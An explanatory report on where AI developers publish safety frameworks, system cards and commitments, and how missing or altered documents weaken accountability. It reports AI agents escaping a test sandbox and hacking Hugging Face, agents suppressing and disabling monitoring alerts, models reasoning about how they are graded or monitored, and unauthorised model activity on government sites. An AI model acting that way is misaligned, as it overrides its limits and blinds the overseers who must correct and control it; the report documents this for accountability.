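# AI developers' public safety pages: where safety commitments are published, and what happens when they are missing, moved or changed

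## What is a safety page, and what documents does it lead to?

A safety page is a page on an AI developer's website that states the developer's safety commitments or leads to the documents that do. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish how they test those models for danger and what they will do if a test turns out badly. Most of these documents are on the companies' own websites.

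Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its safety page the Transparency Hub. The version of 23 July 2026 covers the company's testing, security, governance and child-safety work, and most sections list the outside pledges that the work relates to. The page links to longer documents. It also has archived copies at the bottom for each half-year since January 2025, so readers can see what Anthropic published a year ago.

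### The kinds of document

The best-known document is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from its most capable models. These risks usually include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and a model that its developer can no longer control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

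Most frameworks use thresholds. The developer picks a dangerous ability, sets a level of it that would call for stronger protection, tests its models against that level, and ties a consequence to the result. The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) issued as a beta version on 18 December 2023, is a fairly simple example. It covered four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would grade every model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after adding safeguards. A model counted as medium in cybersecurity if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, for instance by more than halving the time they needed. It counted as high if, among other things, it could find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human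 intervention. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the idea but cuts the list to three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It now has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. A third version may be coming. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

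Developers revise their frameworks, in some cases often, so a framework has no single publication date. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of these documents called *Published company policies*. Its Anthropic entry shows nine versions between September 2023 and mid-2026, five of them from 2026. A framework sets out what the developer has committed to do if a model proves dangerous, but it is a poor place to find out whether any model has proved dangerous.

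At least two developers now publish a second framework, written to comply with new laws, alongside their older voluntary one. Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed with a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Both companies kept the voluntary document to state what they think good practice is. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, while its tiers for cyber offence and harmful manipulation are in the compliance framework. Someone who read only the better-known voluntary policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no published tiers for cyberattacks.

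A system card, which some developers call a model card, gives the test results for a particular model and is published with it. Anthropic's cards include scores on standard benchmarks, known limitations, some information about training, and the results of safety tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Anthropic promises a card or an addendum with each new model family.

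Risk reports are a newer kind of document, which Anthropic committed to in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, gives the interval between reports as three to six months. Each report covers the company's AI systems together, whereas a system card covers one release. It explains how harm could occur, what safeguards are in place, how high Anthropic judges the overall risk to be, and whether the company has decided to continue development and deployment in light of that. This is the document for a reader who wants to know whether the developer thinks its models are safe enough, and why. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, receive each report. Since 29 April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside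 review of a report, according to Anthropic's dated notes on the policy. The public may see less than the trustees do, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on publication and redactions.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's prohibitions include terrorism and violent extremism, child exploitation, and deceptive activity around elections. Anthropic revises the policy as it learns how people use its models, and enforces it with automated filters, human investigators and account bans. A usage policy contains much less about the limits a developer sets on its own conduct, so readers can easily give it too much weight as a safety commitment.

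There is also a list of voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law obliges the developer to make. Anthropic's safety page refers to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, an accord on elections, a set of child-safety principles from the charity Thorn, and several others. The list grows when the company signs another pledge. Readers can learn from it what the developer has promised to outsiders, but for the wording they have to read the pledges themselves, as Anthropic recommends.

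Some developers also publish a description of how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 and acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Model Spec is therefore a statement of aims rather than a description of the product.

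### From the White House to Seoul

The practice is young. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to a set of pledges, which White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lays out. There were eight of them. The companies would:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities and societal harms, with outside experts taking part;
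2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from an AI system;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
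8. build AI systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer.

The public promise to publish system cards grew out of the sixth pledge in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The pledge commits each company to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

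The promise is looser than it looks. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish, which is reasonable, but they decide which findings those are. The text sets no date, format or place for the reports. It also covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every later flagship model. If the frontier moves as new models are released, a company could release a strong model without having to publish a report on it, because a rival's model was stronger.

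Eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They signed a different scope clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares new models with the most advanced model that the signing company itself has produced. This rule is stricter for a company well behind the leaders, because it covers each model that becomes the company's new best. Two companies that both signed "the White House commitments" can therefore owe reports on different sets of models.

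Both texts say that the companies intend the pledges to last until regulation covers substantially the same ground. Neither provides for anyone to check that the companies keep them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, noted at the time in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement gave no method for holding the companies accountable.

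None of the eight pledges required a safety framework. The idea came from METR, and Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a beta version three months later and presented it as another way to meet its July pledges. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

That same month, the United Kingdom and South Korea turned the practice into a pledge. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen signatories. All seven companies from the first White House round signed, as did Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. The opening passage of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) restates the White House pledges almost item for item. The new commitment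 is to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

Signatories to the Seoul text commit to assessing risks across a model's life, including before release. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and set out what they will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. They will also report publicly on how they are carrying out these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. A signatory may change its approach as the science develops, but must publish the change and its reasons. A footnote adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is a stricter standard than any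 in the White House text.

### How many frameworks there are

METR studied three frameworks in August 2024. By March 2025, the month after the French summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, and the December 2025 edition still lists twelve. They belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, bringing the total to twenty signatories, eight of which are not on the list.

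The number shows how many companies have published something of the right kind, and METR notes that listing a document does not endorse its substance. METR also checked the twelve for nine common elements. All of them describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine contain capability thresholds (Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's do not), and eight contain conditions for halting development. The Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds by estimated risk or by the setting in which people use the model, so a framework can omit capability thresholds without necessarily breaking the promise, though it then gives readers less to check.

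The total can also stay steady while developers rewrite much of what they have published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report in which an advocacy group grades the main developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of this publication is no longer voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework on their websites.

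### Four questions to put to a safety document

A reader who wants to hold a developer to its word can ask the same four questions about any of these documents: does it exist, can readers find it, does it stay unchanged at a stable address, and does it contain anything they could check?

Several signatories of the Seoul promise missed its deadline, so a promised document may not exist. Even a document that exists can be hard to find, because a company could satisfy the letter of the White House reporting pledge with a file that no page on its site links to.

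A safety page can be stable and still be revised. OpenAI called its first framework "a living document", and the Seoul text expects approaches to evolve. But readers need to be able to find the version that was in force on a given day and see what has changed since. Governments are no better than companies at keeping links working. When Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, fetched the White House address of the fact sheet that announced the July 2023 pledges on 20 March 2026, it got "Page Not Found". The text of the pledges survives on an archive site for the Biden White House.

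Whether a document contains anything checkable is probably the hardest of the four to settle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. Outsiders may be unable to check even a precise commitment. Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its new policy in February 2026. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. On 2 April it announced that it had met two of them. One was to complete a comprehensive internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. That goal is specific and has a clear end point, but the report is internal, so readers have only Anthropic's word that it is finished.

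## Why does it matter that a safety commitment is public and easy to find?

A published commitment lets outsiders compare what a developer said it would do with what it does. Holding the developer to it takes four steps: the developer states the commitment, someone outside the company finds it, that person checks it against the developer's conduct, and somebody imposes a consequence, such as a damaging news story, a lost contract or a lawsuit. Each step is impossible without the one before it.

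A dispute in February 2026 followed most of these steps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with the release and said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous".

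The Midas Project could base its accusation on OpenAI's published rules and on SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and, as Fortune points out, prohibits misleading statements about compliance. But comparing OpenAI's conduct with its rules was difficult because the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised.

### How the chain breaks

Critics can't accuse a developer of breaking a safety framework it never wrote, which gives an odd advantage to the company that promised least. They can still complain that the company ought to have a framework, especially if it signed the Seoul commitments, but that complaint is much weaker than showing that the company released a dangerous model against its own rules.

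When a safety commitment is hard to find, a regulator with lawyers will probably still track it down, but a parent, a small business or a reporter on a deadline may give up. If hardly anyone has read the commitment, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the developer has kept it.

Altered documents are worse in one respect, because the critic may not realise that anything is wrong. Suppose a developer publishes a framework in January that promises to run new bioweapons tests before every major release. It releases a major model on 10 June. On 1 July it replaces the framework at the same address with a version that requires new tests only when the developer judges a model to be substantially more capable than the last one. In September a critic reads the June model's system card and notices that the bioweapons results come from an older model.

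The developer broke its promise on 10 June under the January version of the framework, but it may have done nothing wrong under the version on the website in September. The critic therefore needs the January text and some proof that it was still in force on the day of the release.

If the July version had instead tightened the rule, a critic relying on it would be accusing the developer of breaking a promise it had not yet made. Honest developers therefore have their own reason to keep old versions available. If the developer had loosened the rule on 1 June, nine days before the release, there would be no breach, but most readers would want to know about the timing, and they could learn it only from a dated record. The critic also needs the system card as it stood on 10 June, since the developer could have added or removed results afterwards.

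A critic who has the right version still needs evidence of what the developer did, and that evidence is often private. A promise of "robust monitoring", for example, could mean that people watch a model under test or that another AI system does, and a reader could not tell which from the promise alone. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems for this, or on written instructions to the model.

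### Who reads these documents, and what they do with them

Journalists use safety pages to compare what a company has said with what it has done. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the state's allegations alongside a post on OpenAI's website in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that the company's first commitment was to build AI in service of humanity. Researchers and watchdog groups work more systematically, grading the documents, comparing developers, and looking for releases that do not match the rules, as the Midas Project did.

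Regulators can go further than either group, because they can demand the documents behind a public statement. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coalition of 15 states responded by demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026), the coalition demanded, among other things, all materials relating to OpenAI's internal reviews and public statements about the intrusion. Investigators could use these to compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time.

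Customers use safety statements to decide whether to buy a product or let their children use it. PPC Land reports that OpenAI ran advertisements on LinkedIn telling parents that ChatGPT included "always-on teen safety protections". Parents have few ways to test such a claim before relying on it.

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement that describes the risks of the business to investors. In its amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite. An investor can check whether the company's safety page gives the same impression of the risks.

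Employees are in the best position to check whether a company keeps its public safety commitments, since they can see both the commitments and what the company does. They also have the most to lose by speaking up. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If that is true, it would have made employees less likely to report a broken commitment.

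### How a public statement becomes evidence

A voluntary safety commitment can carry legal weight in the United States because state and federal laws prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law. A company does not have to tell the public that it tests its models in secure conditions, but once it says so, the statement can be unlawful if it is misleading.

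A plaintiff in such a case has to show what the company said and that the truth was different. The first part is easy if the statement is public and someone has kept a dated copy. In the complaint in an earlier suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleges everything about the company's public statements "upon personal knowledge", and all other matters only "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for things they believe but have not witnessed.

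The second part is harder, especially when statements are vague. PPC Land reports that the Florida complaint quotes OpenAI calling safety "core to our mission". The state argues that OpenAI's assurances were false, and cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in around 45% of answers about world events. That finding may well count against a claim that the product is reliable, but it does much less to disprove a claim about a company's mission. American courts also often treat general boasting as mere sales talk. A framework with specific thresholds and tests is much more useful to a plaintiff, which also gives a cautious company a reason not to write one.

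Plaintiffs can also use a company's warnings against it. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on years of public remarks by the companies' leaders about catastrophic risk, and on Anthropic's filing to investors. The groups argue that the companies knew about the danger and carried on without a realistic plan to prevent it. They do not claim that the warnings were false.

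A company that publishes an honest account of its risks may be giving evidence to its opponents, so its lawyers will probably advise it to publish less. Legal duties to disclose reduce the temptation to do so, because staying silent is then also risky.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

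The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, closed environments secure enough to stop a model from getting out and causing damage. The state alleges that the agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

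Where the state first makes this accusation, it describes the assurances in general terms and names no particular page or framework. It is more specific about OpenAI's later publications. Bonta cites an early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites a research report that OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state is therefore using OpenAI's own publications as part of its proof that the company's earlier assurances were misleading.

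Only some of the state's claims depend on what OpenAI told the public. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists misleading safety statements under fraud and the development of powerful models without adequate safeguards under unfairness. The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. It could have brought the unfairness and nuisance claims even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety. OpenAI's public assurances allowed the state to claim fraud as well, which does not require the court to decide how much safety testing is enough.

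OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also denied that OpenAI had obstructed the investigation. He said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. In these quoted replies, OpenAI does not address whether its earlier assurances about monitoring and sandboxes were accurate. However, NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack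 that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from any unlawful conduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled user could make the total very large. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

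### Seeing is not the same as being able to act

The best-known objection to relying on publication comes from the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*. They wrote about demands to open up algorithms, but their argument also applies to safety documents. They give ten reasons to doubt what people who call for transparency tend to assume, that seeing how something works is enough to understand and control it. The first reason is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If the people who see a problem cannot make anyone fix it, disclosure achieves little and may make the public more cynical.

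Several of their other reasons also apply to safety pages. A company can disclose so much that the important part is hard to find. Disclosure can make individuals responsible for finding, interpreting and acting on the information, though most have neither the time nor the training. And a disclosure describes a system at one moment, but the system keeps changing.

The California case supports part of this objection. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this number is higher than anything the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, so someone who had read every page on OpenAI's website would not have known it. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public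 information and blog posts. If so, the company gave investigators published material in place of the evidence they had asked for.

The usual reply is that publication was never meant to be enough on its own. Ananny and Crawford give reasons not to stop at transparency, but those reasons are compatible with wanting it as a first step. A reader who has no power over a developer can take a published promise to someone who does, as the Midas Project tried to do. According to Myrow, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thinks the California suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to improve its safeguards. He also thinks discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. An ordinary reader can't force either outcome, but the state is trying to, partly by using OpenAI's public assurances.

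This reply is convincing only where someone with legal authority is willing to act. California has a large public law office, jurisdiction over OpenAI's home city and a broad statute. A critic of a developer based elsewhere may have none of these and may have to rely on bad publicity. Even in California, the fuller account may never come out because, as Myrow points out, the parties could settle before trial.

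## Where do developers publish their safety documents?

Developers have no agreed place or name for the safety documents on their websites. Anthropic gathers most of its material on one hub page and keeps old copies of that page. OpenAI publishes its documents in at least four kinds of location. It records some changes carefully, but a newcomer could easily read one document and miss a more important one. Other companies use different titles for the same kind of framework.

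### Anthropic's hub and its archives

Anthropic presented its Transparency Hub as a single response to the separate documentation requirements of voluntary pledges and transparency schemes. At publication, the section on voluntary commitments covered 72 promises the company had made over the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. An early copy, which Anthropic has kept as a PDF, is marked as last updated on 19 November 2024, 16 months after the company signed the White House pledges.

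Readers can use the hub's lists of related pledges to find the practices that correspond to a particular promise. In the version of 23 July 2026, which was still online on 23 October, Anthropic names the Seoul commitments in five of about twenty sections (those on its frameworks, risk identification, risk assessments, information sharing and public reports) and the G7 code of conduct in thirteen. Someone who only wants to know what Anthropic is doing about its Seoul commitments can read five short sections and skip the material on elections, education and data centres.

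Each of these links names a whole pledge, never a specific clause. A reader who wants to know how Anthropic would keep its Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky has to consult the Responsible Scaling Policy. None of the lists includes the White House pledges of July 2023, even though Anthropic's system cards fulfill much of the sixth.

The wording also commits Anthropic to less than the layout suggests. The company introduces the page as an account of how it is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, but does not mark which ones it has already met. It introduces its list of testing methods with "we may employ the following techniques", so the list is not a promise to use every method on every model.

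The page gives the date of its last update but has no change log, so a reader has to compare two copies to find out what Anthropic altered. The archives have copies only at six-month intervals. If Anthropic had softened a sentence in February and restored it in May, the archived copies might not show the change.

An archived copy of the hub also doesn't preserve the documents it links to. In another saved PDF of the hub, Anthropic links to the usage policy and the security-reporting policy at their ordinary web addresses, so anyone who follows those links will presumably get the current policies, whatever the date of the PDF. The hub links to other material too, including a Trust Center for security certificates, a Privacy Center, a help centre, and separate blogs for the company's red-team and alignment researchers. To reconstruct everything Anthropic had published on a given day, a reader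 would need dated copies of all of these.

### OpenAI's safety page and system cards

OpenAI's general safety page, *Safety at every step*, is an introduction for the public. The copy of 2 November 2026 sums up the company's approach in three steps (teach, test and share) and has short entries on child safety, private information, deepfakes, bias and elections. It is a reasonable starting point for a parent, but not for someone who wants to know the level of cyber capability at which OpenAI would stop developing a model.

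The safety page has also listed links to more technical documents. In early September 2026, ConductAtlas, an outside tracker of changes to companies' web pages, recorded that several links to system cards and technical reports had disappeared from the visible list and that OpenAI had added a "Load more" button. ConductAtlas rated the change as low severity, which seems right if the documents were still available behind the button. However, a program that archives the page without pressing the button would probably miss the hidden links, which could matter to anyone who relies on saved copies.

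The system cards are on a separate subdomain. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* listed eight recent updates: four new cards and four additions to the documentation of existing models. One of the new cards was for a tool that detects child sexual abuse images, so OpenAI also issues cards for much smaller systems than its flagship models.

Safety information about one model can be spread across several documents. For example, OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Information about its sibling, GPT-6 Luna, appears in an appendix to the Astra card, in an October update that also covers GPT-6 Sol, and in an addendum dated 29 October. OpenAI documented a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an addendum to the Astra card. A reader who knows only a model's name may not realise that its safety results are under another model's name.

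The Astra card is the best example of OpenAI's record-keeping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a publication date of 3 September at the top, followed by a change log. By 20 October the log had six entries:

- On 9 September, OpenAI clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training. It also expanded the section's account of its limitations, with a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.
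- The same day, it revised the section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. It removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion, and added examples.
- On 22 September, it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.
- It also added the appendix on Sol and Luna that day.
- A third entry from 22 September notes that OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix.
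- On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

This is much more helpful than a "last updated" date alone, because readers can see which section changed and usually why. For example, a journalist who read the card on launch day can learn that the alignment section now has a fuller warning.

The log's HealthBench entry, however, gives neither the wrong figures nor the corrected ones, so a reader can't tell from it whether the mistake had made Astra look better or worse. The log doesn't include the deleted plot either. To see the original figures or the plot, a reader needs a copy of the card from before the edit.

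Comparing cards is even harder. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that the scores listed for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at their release. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have different scores in its own card and in Astra's without either being a mistake.

OpenAI also publishes the card's opening summary on its main website and refers readers there to the full card. This is convenient for people who won't read the whole card, but OpenAI has to update both copies whenever it changes the summary.

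Older cards are in other places. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card as a PDF and an addendum on sensitive conversations as a second PDF. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, is a page on the main website. OpenAI describes its safety approach there as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so a reader who wants the details has to find those cards too.

A system card normally describes a model at launch. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI also launched a separate safety evaluations hub for continuing updates on how often its models make things up or produce harmful content, and how often attempts to bypass their safeguards succeed.

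### OpenAI's frameworks and posts

OpenAI publishes its frameworks as PDF files. The second version of the Preparedness Framework has its version number and date, 15 April 2025, on the first page. Its file name is different from that of the 2023 beta, so publishing it did not overwrite the old document.

An appendix lists twelve changes from the beta version, including some removals. In it, OpenAI says that it would handle persuasion through other policies, that it had dropped the "low" and "medium" grades because they played no part in its work, and that it was giving less priority to safety drills. The list covers "key changes", so a careful reader would still want to compare the two texts.

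Version numbers are only useful if other documents refer to them. OpenAI reports in the summary at the top of the Astra card that the model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity "under our Preparedness Framework", but gives no version number. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. It also said it would halt further development at Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. Two weeks before the Astra card came out, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the update was under way. A reader of the card therefore needs to know whether OpenAI judged Astra under the 2025 rules or newer ones.

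OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no date or version number in its text. A reader who has saved the PDF can date it only from OpenAI's separate announcement, which gives 28 May 2026. OpenAI promises to publish a change log within 30 days of any material update, but the framework does not define "material".

It matters which of the two files a reader finds first, because their labels and definitions of harm differ. The top cyber tier in the compliance framework is worded almost identically to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI calls it Tier 3. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the compliance framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

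OpenAI also describes important safety rules in ordinary posts. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research and releases* listed 59 posts. The latest twenty included no safety framework and no system card, but several contained rules or promises. In one, OpenAI made commitments to Australia after unauthorised activity by its models affected government websites there. Another set out a framework for reporting cases of misaligned behaviour and included the first six reports.

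OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, contains some of the most specific statements. OpenAI writes that it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It also says it believes the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. This last statement is more concrete than much of the Preparedness Framework, but it is unclear how binding OpenAI means it to be. "We believe the responsible approach is" expresses an opinion about good practice, and OpenAI could change its practice without amending any framework.

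A one-off document can quickly go out of date. On 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a PDF on how it was carrying out its voluntary commitments. The PDF described the rules of the beta framework, which OpenAI replaced a little over two months later, but it is still useful as a record of February 2025. Anthropic's hub covers similar topics, but Anthropic revises it, so it is a better source for current information, and readers need archives to see earlier versions.

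The table compares the main pages and files. "Not found" means that the copy from the date shown did not contain the item.

| Document | Format | Date or version | Record of changes | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Transparency Hub | Web page | 23 July 2026 | Half-yearly archives; change log not found | 23 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: general safety page | Web page | Not found | Not found | 2 November 2026 |
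| OpenAI: deployment safety hub | Web page on a subdomain | In the titles of some entries | Separate entries for updates | 24 November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra card | Web page on the same subdomain | 3 September 2026 | Six dated entries | 20 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | PDF | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | List of twelve key changes | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | PDF | Not found | Promised after material updates | 28 May 2026 |
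| OpenAI: research and safety posts | List of web pages | Not found in the list | Not found | 25 November 2026 |

### The other developers

The twelve frameworks that METR listed in December 2025 have twelve different titles. Magic, for example, has an AGI Readiness Policy and Nvidia has a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Searching the developers' websites for "safety framework" could therefore miss several of them. Microsoft's framework also shares its title, "Frontier Governance Framework", with the compliance framework that OpenAI published five months after METR's list, so a search for that title could find either one.

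For the other large developers, METR's December 2025 edition gives the following:

| Developer | Title of framework | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
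| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion; large-scale unlawful discrimination |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
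| Mistral AI | None listed | |
| Zhipu.ai | None listed | |
| DeepSeek | None listed | |

Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai had promised a framework at Seoul, but DeepSeek was not among the original signatories. Absence from METR's list is decent evidence that a company had no framework of the usual kind by the end of 2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, and it doesn't indicate whether the company issues model cards.

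Lists like this one go out of date quickly. METR's December edition has version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is now at version 3.4. A list of titles also doesn't show whether a company logs its changes or keeps old versions online, and those questions remain open for all nine developers in the table.

METR's comparison gives some measure of how inconsistent the documents are. All twelve frameworks except Cohere's cover biological weapons in some form, six cover automated AI research, and only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's cover manipulation or persuasion. Some of this variation is sensible, since a company that mainly sells business software has different risks from one that is trying to automate AI research. But a reader who wants to compare how developers guard against mass persuasion, for example, will find that most of these documents don't cover it, and will have to look elsewhere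 on the developers' websites.

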